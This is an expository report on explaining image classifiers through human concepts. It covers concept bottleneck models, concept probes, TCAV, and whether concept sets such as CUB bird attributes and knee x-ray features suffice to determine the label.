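# Explaining image classifiers through human concepts: probing, concept bottlenecks and the assumption that the concepts suffice

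## What it means to explain an image classifier through concepts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a bird's species or the severity grade of an arthritic knee. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through a long series of layers. The layers between the pixels and the final answer are called hidden layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is called its activation. Training adjusts the weights, picture by picture, until the outputs mostly match the labels that people have supplied.

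Such a network can be very accurate and still hard to interpret. An engineer can print out every activation in a hidden layer, often hundreds or thousands of numbers for a single picture, but nothing in the printout indicates which of them has to do with the shape of a beak. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, observe that surveys of explainable AI had dealt mostly with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that mattered most to the output. A highlighted patch on a bird's head shows a viewer where to look, but not whether its colour, shape or texture made the difference.

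Concept-based methods try to explain a classifier's output in words. A concept is a property with a human name that an image can have, such as "black wings", "hooked beak" or "bone spur". An explanation might be that the model gave a knee a severe grade because it detected bone spurs and a narrow joint space.

### From image to concepts, from concepts to label

The methods produce such explanations by splitting classification into two steps. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write x for the image, y for its label and c for the list of k concept values that human annotators record for the image. A concept predictor g estimates a score for each concept from the image, ĉ = g(x). A label predictor f then estimates the label from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ), so the whole model is f(g(x)).

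Usually g is a large deep network and f is small enough to read, often a single weighted sum for each label. A user can therefore follow the reasoning from concepts to label, but how g gets from grey pixels to "bone spur" stays as obscure as in any other network. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) call this selective interpretability.

One of their illustrations is a photograph of a living room. The concept predictor gives "indoor" a score of 0.8 and wrongly gives "bed" the same score. Suppose, using weights invented for this example, that the label predictor computes a bedroom score as 3 times "bed" plus 1 times "indoor", and a living-room score as 2 times "indoor" minus 1 times "bed". The bedroom score is 3.2 and the living-room score is 0.8, so the predicted label is bedroom. "Bed" contributes 2.4 of the 3.2. If someone who can see that there is no bed sets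 the "bed" score to 0, the bedroom score falls to 0.8, the living-room score rises to 1.6, and the label changes to living room. Replacing a predicted concept value in this way and recomputing the label is called an intervention.

### Analysing a finished network or building a new one

The same scheme serves two purposes, which are often confused. An auditor may want to know what happens inside a finished network that goes straight from pixels to labels. Without changing the network, she feeds it pictures whose concepts she already knows, records the activations in a hidden layer, and trains a small classifier, called a concept probe, on those activations for each concept. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a new picture shows black wings, the layer contains that information. The network up to that layer, together with the probes, serves as g, and the auditor can then fit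 an f that reproduces the network's outputs from the probes' scores.

A developer who can train a new network can go further and make it base its decision on the concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has exactly one neuron for each concept. Training pushes each neuron's output towards the value that annotators recorded for its concept, and the rest of the network computes the class from those outputs alone.

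In the bottleneck model, f(g(x)) is the classifier itself, whereas in the audit it is a second model whose explanations are useful only to the extent that it behaves like the classifier. Even a very accurate probe does not guarantee this. As Lee and colleagues point out, the probe is trained separately from the network, so it may pick up a correlation between activations and concept that plays no part in the network's computation.

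The label predictor in a bottleneck has to predict the true species, whereas an auditor's has to predict the network's answer, including its mistakes. If a network has learned to rely on the forest behind the bird, plumage and beak concepts might determine the species perfectly and still fail to predict the network's answer for a woodpecker on a lawn.

Both uses are meant to explain a prediction in terms that a radiologist or birdwatcher already knows, and to give some help in tracing errors. If the model gets a knee wrong, one can check whether the error lies in its estimate of the joint space or in the grade it derived from a correct estimate, though in the audit this works only if f tracks the network closely. The bottleneck has the advantage when a person wants to correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the x-ray can overwrite one number and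 read off the new grade. With a probe she has no such number to overwrite, and Koh and colleagues note that even when some combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations to alter only that concept.

Building a concept bottleneck requires a new round of training and, in the original form of the method, concept labels for the training images. An auditor also needs images with known concepts, but she can examine a network that is already in use. However, that network may never have learned the concepts she is looking for, a risk the developer avoids.

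### From attribute classifiers to concept bottlenecks

Before deep networks became dominant, computer vision researchers were already predicting named properties first and labels second. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) wanted to determine whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for attributes such as "bald", "eyeglasses" and "round jaw", and a final classifier that compared the two photographs' attribute scores. To get training data, they paid online workers to label photographs and kept a label only when three workers agreed. In a month, they collected more than 125,000 confirmed labels for under $5,000. On a standard collection of face photographs, the attribute method cut the error rate by about 24% relative to the best earlier result.

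The researchers wanted as many attributes as they could get, because gender, age and race alone do not identify a person. They also suspected that many cues to identity cannot be described concisely, so they added "simile" classifiers, which score how closely a part of one face resembles the same part of a reference person's face. Attributes and similes together cut the error rate by about 32%, eight points more than attributes alone. Some of that gain may reflect information that the 65 words left out. But the attribute classifiers were also unreliable (accuracy on "wavy hair" was about 64%), and the similes may partly have made up for their mistakes. Missing concepts and badly predicted concepts both lead to wrong labels, so telling them apart takes a separate test.

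Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals for which their system had no training pictures. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal to match an existing table from psychology, which records how strongly people associate each kind with 85 attributes. Their system learned to detect the attributes from pictures of other animals, then identified a new animal by its attribute description. It therefore learned g from images and took the link from concepts to label from the table. The system could not distinguish two animals with the same row in such a table, however well it detected attributes.

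Networks trained end to end, from pixels to labels, soon became more accurate than these systems. According to Koh and colleagues, concept layers were then used mainly where training examples were few and shared concepts might carry over to unfamiliar classes, until researchers began using them again around 2018 in deep networks for specific tasks such as diagnosing retinal disease. Their 2020 paper made the method general by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept and adding a training penalty for concept scores that differ from their annotations. The resulting models were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks, and some were slightly more accurate on knee x-rays, which weakened the old belief that a concept layer must greatly reduce accuracy.

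Knab and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, and their count rises from 2 in 2020 to 11 in 2023 and 50 in 2025. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images, and a linear label predictor is by far the most common choice. They also separate two decisions that earlier work tended to run together. Semantics covers which concepts the model should use and what they mean, while grounding covers how the model connects each concept to patterns in the image. A model can get one right and the other wrong, for example by reliably detecting concepts that don't matter for the task.

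*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes one of the two image collections that recur throughout this work. The dataset, known as CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers rather than bird experts labelled each photograph yes or no for the 312 attributes Caltech lists, such as wing colour and beak shape.

The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) has gathered knee x-rays and clinical data from people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Radiologists graded the severity of the disease in each knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, and for many knees they also scored features such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing.

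### The assumption that the concepts suffice

All of these methods assume that someone who knew only the values of the chosen concepts could work out the label as well as someone who had the image.

The x-ray collection contains a case in which the concepts do not suffice. The Osteoarthritis Initiative scored most of the additional features only for participants who had ever reached grade 2 or higher in at least one knee. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers in filling in zeros, assuming that people without diagnosed osteoarthritis did not have the features. As a result, the concept records gave no way to tell most grade 0 knees from most grade 1 knees. A radiologist had assigned the different grades by looking at the x-rays, so the images held information relevant to the distinction, but no label predictor could have recovered it from the concept values. Koh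 and colleagues merged the two grades and used a four-level scale.

The gap here came from how the records were kept. Medicine may well have names for what separates the two grades, but f can use only the recorded concepts. Merging the grades was a reasonable repair, but it removes the distinction that the concepts could not capture, so it won't work for a clinic that needs to know which patients are at grade 1.

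An incomplete set of concepts is usually hard to spot. Knab and colleagues note that developers seldom know all the relevant concepts in advance. When one is missing, the model may lose accuracy, or the scores for other concepts may carry the missing information, a problem known as leakage. In May 2026, they found no benchmark suite that tested the quality and use of concepts as well as accuracy. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) offered one that November, and its five criteria for models with annotated concepts include leakage and "output completeness".

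Tests of this kind often rely on two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain one is about something before learning the answer. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. With 200 equally common bird species, the entropy of the label is about 7.6 bits. A yes-or-no concept can remove at most one bit on average, and it does so only if "yes" and "no" are equally likely. It takes at least eight such concepts to give every species its own combination, since seven allow only 128 combinations. In practice it takes more, because many concepts are rare and many overlap. For example, once one knows that a bird has black wings, learning that its back is also black removes little uncertainty.

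Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another, on average. It is zero if the concepts and the label are independent, and it equals the label's whole entropy if the concepts determine the label. Suppose a concept record is shared by equal numbers of grade 0 and grade 1 knees. Someone with only the record has one bit of uncertainty about the grade and will guess right half the time. If nine in ten of those knees are grade 0, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits and the best guess is right 90% of the time. Accuracy can therefore be high even when the concepts provide no information about the rarer grade.

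Concepts suffice if, once they are known, seeing the image would not further reduce uncertainty about the label. Some uncertainty may remain, because the image itself may leave doubt. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, for example, two radiologists graded each x-ray and sometimes disagreed.

Mutual information counts every statistical connection, however complex, so a set of concepts can carry all the information about a label even when a simple weighted sum of them fails to extract it. It also depends on whether one measures a concept's true value or its predicted score. The true answer to "does this bird have black wings?" carries at most one bit, but a predicted score such as 0.8137 can carry much more, and some of that extra information may have nothing to do with wings.

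## Choosing concepts and checking that they determine the label

Many papers call a set of concepts "complete" if it contains all the information needed for the label, but they differ in how strict this requirement is. Let X be the image, Y the label and C the true concept values, and let H(Y|C) be the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the concept values are known. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) calls a set incomplete whenever H(Y|C) is above zero. By this definition, a set is complete only if each combination of concept values occurs with only one label.

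*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses a weaker condition, I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0, where I(Y;X|C) is the mutual information between label and image among images with the same concept values. Knab and colleagues write the same condition as y ⊥ x | c, meaning that label and image are independent once the concepts are fixed. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) describes such concepts as a "sufficient statistic" for the label. In this report, a concept set is sufficient if I(Y;X|C) = 0, and strictly sufficient if H(Y|C) = 0.

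Strict sufficiency implies sufficiency, as one can see from the identity

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C).

Mutual information and the entropy of a label cannot be negative. If H(Y|C) is zero, the right-hand side is zero minus a non-negative number, so both sides must be zero.

The converse fails when labels are noisy. Suppose 100 knees have the same concept record, radiologists gave 80 of them grade 2 and 20 of them grade 3, and the grade depended only on who happened to read the x-ray. Someone with the concept record has about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the grade, and seeing the x-ray as well doesn't reduce it. The concepts are therefore sufficient but not strictly sufficient. Verghese and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the known concepts and some unknown ones together determine the label, so any remaining uncertainty comes from missing concepts. A developer can't always assume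 this. Adding a concept may resolve uncertainty caused by a missing property, but it won't settle a disagreement between two radiologists reading the same x-ray.

Neither condition requires the concepts to cause the label. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis very well even if causing swelling in a patient would not give her arthritis.

For an auditor, Y is the output of the network she is examining. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same picture, so H(Y|X,C) becomes zero and the two conditions coincide. Concepts can then be strictly sufficient for the network's output even if they are useless for predicting the true label. For example, if a bad classifier outputs "crow" for every bird with black wings and "gull" for every other bird, one concept fully determines its output. The completeness score that auditors use also concerns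 the network's output rather than the true label.

Concepts that determine the label may still be impossible to recognise in an image. Egg colour might separate two species perfectly, but a photograph of the adult bird doesn't show it. The knee x-rays are a milder case. Besides the grade, radiologists scored 18 features, and Koh and colleagues discarded eight of them, including cysts and bone attrition, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. There were too few positive examples to learn from, and keeping these features made the predicted grades worse. Removing a concept can't add information to the true concept values, so the predicted grades most likely improved because the label predictor no longer received unreliable concept predictions.

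### An example with three species

Suppose a collection contains 100 birds, all with black wings. The 40 birds of species A have hooked beaks, while the 30 of species B and the 30 of species C have straight beaks. The developer has chosen two concepts, "hooked beak" and "black wings".

These two values are enough to identify all 40 birds of species A. The other 60 share one concept record, so the best strategy is to call them all B or all C, which is right for 30. The concept-only ceiling, the best label accuracy obtainable from the true concept values, is therefore 70%. In general, the ceiling is the accuracy achieved by giving each image the most common label among images with the same concept record.

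The remaining uncertainty is zero for the 40 birds with hooked beaks and one bit for the other 60, so H(Y|C) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 bits. Without the concepts, the uncertainty about the species is about 1.57 bits. "Hooked beak" accounts for the whole reduction, because every bird in the collection has black wings.

Suppose species B has a white throat and species C does not. Adding "white throat" to the list gives each species its own record, which raises the ceiling to 100% and lowers H(Y|C) to zero. All three concepts are in the usual CUB list. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) prints that list in words, and the first concept appears there as "hooked seabird beak".

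If B and C looked identical and differed only in their song, the original two concepts would already be sufficient, even though the ceiling is 70%, because no photograph could help tell B and C apart. To do better, the developer would need a sound recording.

Errors in the records also lower the ceiling. Suppose crowdworkers record a white throat for 24 of the 30 B birds, missing the other 6 because the birds have turned away, and for 6 of the 30 C birds because the light is misleading. The best guess is then B for the 30 birds recorded with a white throat and C for the 30 recorded without one, which is right for 24 birds in each group. The ceiling is 88%, and H(Y|C) is about 0.43 bits. The same concepts would still separate the species if the records were accurate.

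### Estimating the ceiling from data

In a real collection, the developer has to estimate the ceiling. She takes images with human concept annotations and trains a label predictor on the annotations alone. The predictor should be flexible, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees, rather than a weighted sum. She then tests it on the annotations of held-out images. Testing on the training images would be misleading because, with a hundred or so yes-or-no concepts, almost every image may have a unique combination of annotations, which the predictor could memorise. Finally, she compares the predictor's accuracy on the held-out images with that of the best classifier that uses the images directly.

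Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, ran this check on the bird photographs. They trained a linear model, a neural network with two hidden layers and a set of decision trees to predict the species from 112 of the concepts, as crowdworkers had recorded them for each image. The neural network did best, identifying 37.5% of the held-out birds. Random guessing among the 200 species would get 0.5%, so the annotations carry a lot of information about the species. But widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70% on the same task, and the ordinary image classifier that Koh and colleagues trained reached about 82%.

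A gap like this is evidence against sufficiency. If the concepts were sufficient, no predictor could beat the concept-only ceiling, even if it also used the image. An image classifier that beats it must therefore be using information about the label that the concept values lack.

Identifying the missing information is harder. The list may leave out a concept. The list may be fine but the records wrong, as with the white throats. A yes-or-no answer may be too coarse, since a photograph shows how hooked a beak is and not only whether it is hooked. Or the classifier may be using something that nobody would want as a concept, such as the kind of forest where people tend to photograph a particular species.

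Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band" and not a strict upper limit, because one non-expert annotated each image and an image model may legitimately use differences in degree that yes-or-no records leave out. They also had only 4,796 training images, about 24 per species, and a predictor fitted to so few records may fall short of the best possible one. But the three kinds of predictor gave similar results, which suggests that the records are the main limit. Keeping only the most confident annotations removed more information than noise and lowered accuracy.

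The absence of a gap is only weak evidence that the concepts suffice, because the image classifier may be poor. Two predictors can also have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. In the three-species example, an image classifier that recognised every B and C but never A would be right 60% of the time, below the concept-only ceiling, even though it separates the birds that the concepts confuse. A better test is to train a predictor on the image and the true concept values together. If it does better on held-out data than a predictor trained on the concepts alone, the concepts are not sufficient. The difference between the two predictors' average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, estimates I(Y;X|C) in bits, although a badly trained predictor will distort the estimate.

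In bottleneck models, another symptom is that a label predictor often does better when trained on the concept predictor's probabilities than on the true concept values. This is odd if the probabilities are only imperfect guesses at those values. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez name an insufficient concept set as one cause in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022).

To find out which concepts to add, which accuracy figures do not show, the developer can group the images by concept record and look for groups with more than one label. This would immediately reveal B and C, as well as the grade 0 and grade 1 knees that Koh and colleagues had to merge. She can then show people two images with the same record but different labels and ask what distinguishes them. Koh and colleagues cite Cheng and Bernstein, who had crowdworkers invent concepts by comparing pairs of examples in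 this way.

Even when every class has its own record, a label predictor may be unable to use the difference. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that can score two classes differently only because of concepts that one has and the other lacks. If a class has no concept that its rival lacks, the model gives both classes equal scores on that class's images. This would happen to species C after "white throat" was added, because B has a white throat as well as everything that C has. The true concept values would determine the species, but this model would also need a concept that C has and B lacks, such as "grey throat".

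### How annotation can make concepts sufficient

Most papers that use the bird photographs follow Koh and colleagues, who replaced the crowdworkers' records for individual images with a majority vote for each species. If workers marked black wings on more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph gets "black wings". Koh and colleagues then kept only the concepts present in at least 10 species after the vote, which reduced the original 312 to 112.

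Voting made sense because a single crowdworker had annotated each image and many of the options are hard to tell apart. For the same species, one worker might choose a red belly and another a "rufous" (reddish-brown) one. Koh and colleagues judged that birds of one species mostly share the same attributes, but they acknowledged exceptions when body parts are hidden or when birds differ by sex or age.

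But the vote also changes the concept-only ceiling. Suppose the crowdworkers are much worse at judging throats than in the earlier example and mark a white throat on 16 of the 30 B birds and 14 of the 30 C birds. These records are barely better than a coin toss at telling B from C, and the ceiling is 72%. After a majority vote, every B bird is recorded as having a white throat and every C bird as not having one. This raises the ceiling to 100% without any new observations of the birds.

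The vote does this because it makes the concept values a function of the label, so one has to know a bird's species to look up its voted values. If no two species have the same list of values, the list identifies the species, and H(Y|C) is zero by construction. According to Saralajew and colleagues, each of the 200 species has its own list in the voted data. The check would therefore give a perfect score on these values, but this would show only that the lists differ, not that a person could name the species after noting the 112 properties in a photograph.

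Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted values agree with the crowdworkers' records on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rose only to 84% among the annotations that workers had marked as certain, so careless answers do not explain most of the mismatch. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had seen the concept and the vote had removed it. This can happen to a male's bright plumage if most photographs of the species show the duller female. In the rest, the vote had added a concept that the worker had not seen, such as the leg colour of a bird whose legs are out of the frame.

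These figures change what "concept accuracy" means. A concept predictor that reproduced exactly what the workers saw would match the voted values about 82% of the time. When Saralajew and colleagues trained an ordinary concept bottleneck model on the voted values, it matched about 95% of them. They argue that a model can score so far above 82% only by picking up cues to the species and outputting that species' typical concepts, including some that the picture doesn't show. When they trained and tested the same kind of model on the records for individual images, concept accuracy was about 80%, and species accuracy fell from 73% to 58%.

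They also looked at where the evidence for each concept comes from. They built a model that computes every concept score from one small square patch of the image, and compared the patches with the marked positions of the body parts. After training on voted values, the patch lay close to the right place for 80% of the head concepts but only 18% of the body concepts. Many scores for wings, bellies and tails came from the bird's head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. After training on the records for individual images, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body. The patches for tails and legs were poorly placed in both cases.

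However, Saralajew and colleagues found that models trained on the individual records matched about 84% of the voted values, and they concluded that both kinds of record describe the same underlying attributes. A field guide similarly lists a species' black wings even though some photographs of that species hide them. The voted table reasonably describes what a species looks like, but researchers often use it as if it recorded what is visible in each photograph.

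### Labels with and without a checklist

The knee x-ray concepts come closer to being sufficient, for a different reason. Koh and colleagues note that radiologists directly use bone spurs, joint space narrowing and similar features to assign a Kellgren-Lawrence grade, so the label is largely a summary of the concepts. Two knees with the same grade can still have different concept records, so the records do not simply encode the grade.

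Even here, the concepts determine the grade less strictly than the written definition suggests. When the two radiologists who graded an x-ray disagreed about whether the knee was below grade 2 or whether it had changed over time, a third reader stepped in. For other disagreements, the more senior reader's grade stood. They read joint space narrowing in a similar way, but the record for every other feature comes from a single reader. The recorded features are therefore not always the ones that the person who settled the grade had in mind.

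Koh and colleagues call such tasks "normatively defined" by a set of standard concepts, which is partly why they regard medicine as a promising field for bottlenecks. They contrast these tasks with others, like identifying the painter of a picture or predicting which jokes will be popular. An art historian can name some features of a painter's style, but no agreed list of features determines who painted a canvas. Identifying bird species falls somewhere between these two kinds of task. Birdwatchers have useful lists of field marks, but biologists do not define a species by 112 yes-or-no properties of its appearance.

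Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets in practice are usually insufficient, partly because annotation is expensive. In one experiment, he trained models on the bird data with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck whose label predictor was trained on true concept values identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model that could also pass other image information to its label predictor identified 73.3%. The lower figure reflects the model's mistakes in predicting the 22 concepts as well as the effect of the missing ones, so it isn't the highest accuracy that the 22 concepts alone could give.

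### What it costs to add concepts

Adding a concept can never lower the concept-only ceiling, but it can lower the accuracy of a label predictor trained on limited data. The predictor has one more weight to estimate, and error in that estimate may outweigh the benefit of the concept. With unlimited training data, it would be safest to add as many concepts as possible.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024), build a theory around this trade-off. They treat a concept as a function that gives each input a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so a sink can be a borderline kitchen utensil. A group of these functions is a concept set for a task if it meets two conditions. The first, expressiveness, requires that adding the newest concept reduce the expected error once there are enough training examples. The second, "model-aware inductive bias", requires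 that a model using the concepts do better than one trained on the original input when examples are few. Both conditions depend on the label predictor as well as on the concepts.

For their main theorem they assume that a pretrained model has turned each image into a list of d numbers, called an embedding. CLIP, which places images and pieces of text in a common space, produces lists of this kind. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space, the true label is a weighted sum of the d numbers without noise, and the images spread out equally in all directions. The number of training examples is n and the number of concepts is |C|. The misspecification ε measures how much of the true rule for the label lies outside the concept directions. If ε is zero, the concepts determine the label exactly, so this is a linear version of strict sufficiency. The theorem compares R_C, the expected squared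 error of a model that uses the concepts, with R_b, the error of a model that uses the whole embedding:

R_C = [1 − n(d − |C|) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] × R_b + n[1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] × ε.

The first term grows with the number of concepts, and the second grows with ε, which falls as useful concepts are added. When n is small, the second term is close to zero, so a short list is best. As n grows, the missing information matters more, and a longer list becomes worthwhile.

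The formula cannot be right, because its proof uses a rule for inverting a product of matrices that does not hold in general. The formula fails even with one concept and one training example. If the label is exactly three times the concept score, that example is enough to learn the factor of three and bring the error to zero, but for large d the formula gives an error almost as high as R_b. The trade-off still holds. For ordinary least squares with independent, normally distributed inputs and n ≥ |C| + 2 training examples, a standard calculation gives an expected error of ε(n − 1)/(n − |C| − 1). With ε = 0.1 and 40 examples, the error is about 0.21 for 20 concepts, and adding ten more that do not reduce ε raises it to about 0.43. With 4,000 examples, the error is about 0.10 for either number of concepts.

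Koh and colleagues had earlier analysed a linear case in which the concepts do suffice, apart from noise. They compared a bottleneck with a model that goes directly from input to label, looking at the error that each makes beyond the unavoidable minimum. With many training examples, the ratio of the bottleneck's excess error to the direct model's is at most

(k/d × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input dimensions, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the label and in the concepts. If there are a tenth as many concepts as input dimensions and the label noise has nine times the variance of the concept noise, the bottleneck has at most 19% of the direct model's excess error. The advantage shrinks as k approaches d.

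Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar turn their theory into a procedure for selecting concepts that a language model generates. The procedure rejects any concept whose score hardly varies from image to image, then keeps each remaining one only if it reduces the estimated error on data held back from training. In the three-species example, "black wings" would be rejected because its score would hardly vary, while "white throat" would pass both tests.

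They tried the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, using 20, 30 and 50 concepts and between 40 and 10,000 training images. As they expected, the smaller concept sets did better with few images and the larger ones with many. On the CUB birds and on collections of food and texture photographs, the concept models beat a linear classifier on the full CLIP embedding when trained on fewer than about ten images per class. With more images the full embedding won, which suggests the chosen concepts left out something useful.

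Some information about the label is better left out of the concepts. In another experiment, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained models to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, then tested them on a different mixture. "Indoors" would carry real information about the label in such training data, so a check of sufficiency would count its absence as a gap. They made sure that no concept described the surroundings. Their concept model was more accurate than the full embedding, and its lead grew as the imbalance became more extreme.

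Unreliable concepts also distort the weights. If a concept's score contains random error, least squares shrinks the weight on it towards zero. When the error has the same variance as the concept itself, the weight falls to half its correct value. The weights on other, accurately measured concepts also shift to compensate. Near-duplicates, such as CUB's separate entries for black wings, black upperparts and a black upper tail, add this kind of error but little new information.

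Annotating concepts also takes a lot of work. CUB's 11,788 photographs, with 312 attributes each, required about 3.7 million judgments, and every further concept would require another 11,788. In medicine, each judgment takes an expert's time. Koh and colleagues point out, however, that a doctor who is already looking at an image can add a few annotations with little extra effort, while a new training image may require an invasive procedure. On the knee x-rays, one of their bottleneck models matched an ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. A clinic with few patients and willing radiologists may therefore find it easier to reach a given accuracy by annotating its images in detail than by collecting more.

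A longer list is also harder to read. Knab and colleagues observe that a concept set must be sufficient for the task yet small enough for people to inspect, and that adding concepts to recover accuracy makes the model less interpretable. Verghese and colleagues note that some models have hundreds of concepts and that users generally cannot check them all. In practice, a radiologist or birdwatcher will check the few concepts that seem relevant and leave the rest as the model predicted them.

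## Probing a trained network's hidden layers for concepts

A list of concepts may determine the label perfectly and still be useless for explaining a particular network, because the network may never have learned them. An auditor therefore has to check whether the hidden layers contain information about each concept.

To check for black wings, she records one hidden layer's activations for photographs of birds with and without black wings. She trains a concept probe to tell the two groups apart, then tests it on photographs she left out of training.

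The two groups should be about the same size, because otherwise a probe can score high accuracy without detecting the concept. CUB's crowdworkers marked only 289 of 11,788 photographs as showing a needle-shaped bill (De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025, *On the Performance of Concept Probing*). A probe that always predicted "no" would match the crowdworkers 97.5% of the time.

The probe's accuracy on its own training photographs also means little. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for each of 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. All 148 probes classified every training photograph correctly. A linear probe can nearly always do this when the layer has far more activations than there are training photographs, even if the labels are random.

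As a control, the auditor can shuffle the black-wing labels among the photographs, then train a new probe and test it in the same way. Its accuracy on balanced test photographs should be close to 50%, and repeating the shuffle shows how much accuracy varies by chance. With 100 test photographs, a result of 58% could easily be chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), a study of language models, trains control probes on reassigned labels and subtracts their results from those of the real probes.

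Another control is to run the probe on an untrained network. Random weights preserve much of the information in an image, so a probe may detect a concept such as "green" even in a network that has learned nothing. If the probe does just as well there, training did not produce the information. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses random weights as this kind of control when measuring how much of its own input each layer preserves. One can also fit a linear model that predicts the concept directly from the pixels, as De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues did for each of their image collections. Their pixel model reached 84% accuracy on traffic-sign concepts such as "circular" but only 63% on bird concepts, so a probe accuracy of 85% would be unimpressive for traffic signs but good for birds.

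None of these controls detects a probe that has learned something merely correlated with the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this by training probes without any examples of the concept. For example, they trained an ordinary horse probe and collected photographs without horses that it misclassified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to separate those mistakes from other photographs without horses. Across the 148 objects, the second probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

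The two kinds of probe also had weight vectors that pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The researchers conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. However, some of the similarity is built into the experiment, because the first probe selected the photographs used to train the second. Even a horse probe with a sound but noisy direction would produce some similarity this way. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that accuracy alone cannot show what a probe detects.

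### From a probe to a sensitivity score

Most concept probes are linear. If z is the list of activations for a picture, the probe computes

p = σ(v · z + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

Here v contains one weight for each activation, v · z is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and the probe has weights 1.2, −0.4 and 0.3 and a constant of −1.5. The sum is 2.4 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 1.5 = 1.0, which gives the concept a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts v and b to make p high for pictures with the concept and low for the others.

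The activations for which p is one half form a flat boundary, and v is perpendicular to it, pointing in the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call v a concept activation vector, or CAV. In their version, a user defines a concept by supplying example pictures, 30 in some experiments, and the probe learns to separate those from random pictures.

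Their method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), measures whether a label's score rises when the activations move in that direction. Let h be the network's score for "zebra" before conversion to a probability, written as a function of the activations at the chosen layer. With v scaled to length 1, the sensitivity of "zebra" to "striped" for a given picture is the directional derivative

S = ∇h(z) · v.

The gradient ∇h(z) measures how fast the zebra score changes with each activation. A positive S means a tiny step in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive S. If 90 out of 100 have one, the score is 0.9, whether the effects are large or small.

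Any collection of pictures yields some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe many times, typically 500, against a new batch of random pictures each time, and accept the concept only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. Meaningless directions can give a score near 0 or 1 in a single run, but their scores should average about 0.5 over many runs. The test won't detect a bad set of concept pictures, because every run uses the same set.

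In two widely used networks, the method gave results that fit common sense, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because many of the example CEOs wore suits or ties. For related concepts, they suggest a relative CAV, which separates striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones. This makes the probe less likely to learn what all textures share.

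A perfect probe can still give a misleading TCAV score. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron 1's activation is the picture's brightness, plus 1 if the bird has black wings, and neuron 2's activation is the brightness alone. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 detects black wings without error, so v points along (1, −1). Suppose also that the later layers use only neuron 2 and give darker pictures a higher crow score, h = −z₂. Black wings have no effect on this score. But a step along v lowers neuron 2's activation and raises the crow score, so S is positive for every picture and the TCAV score is 1.

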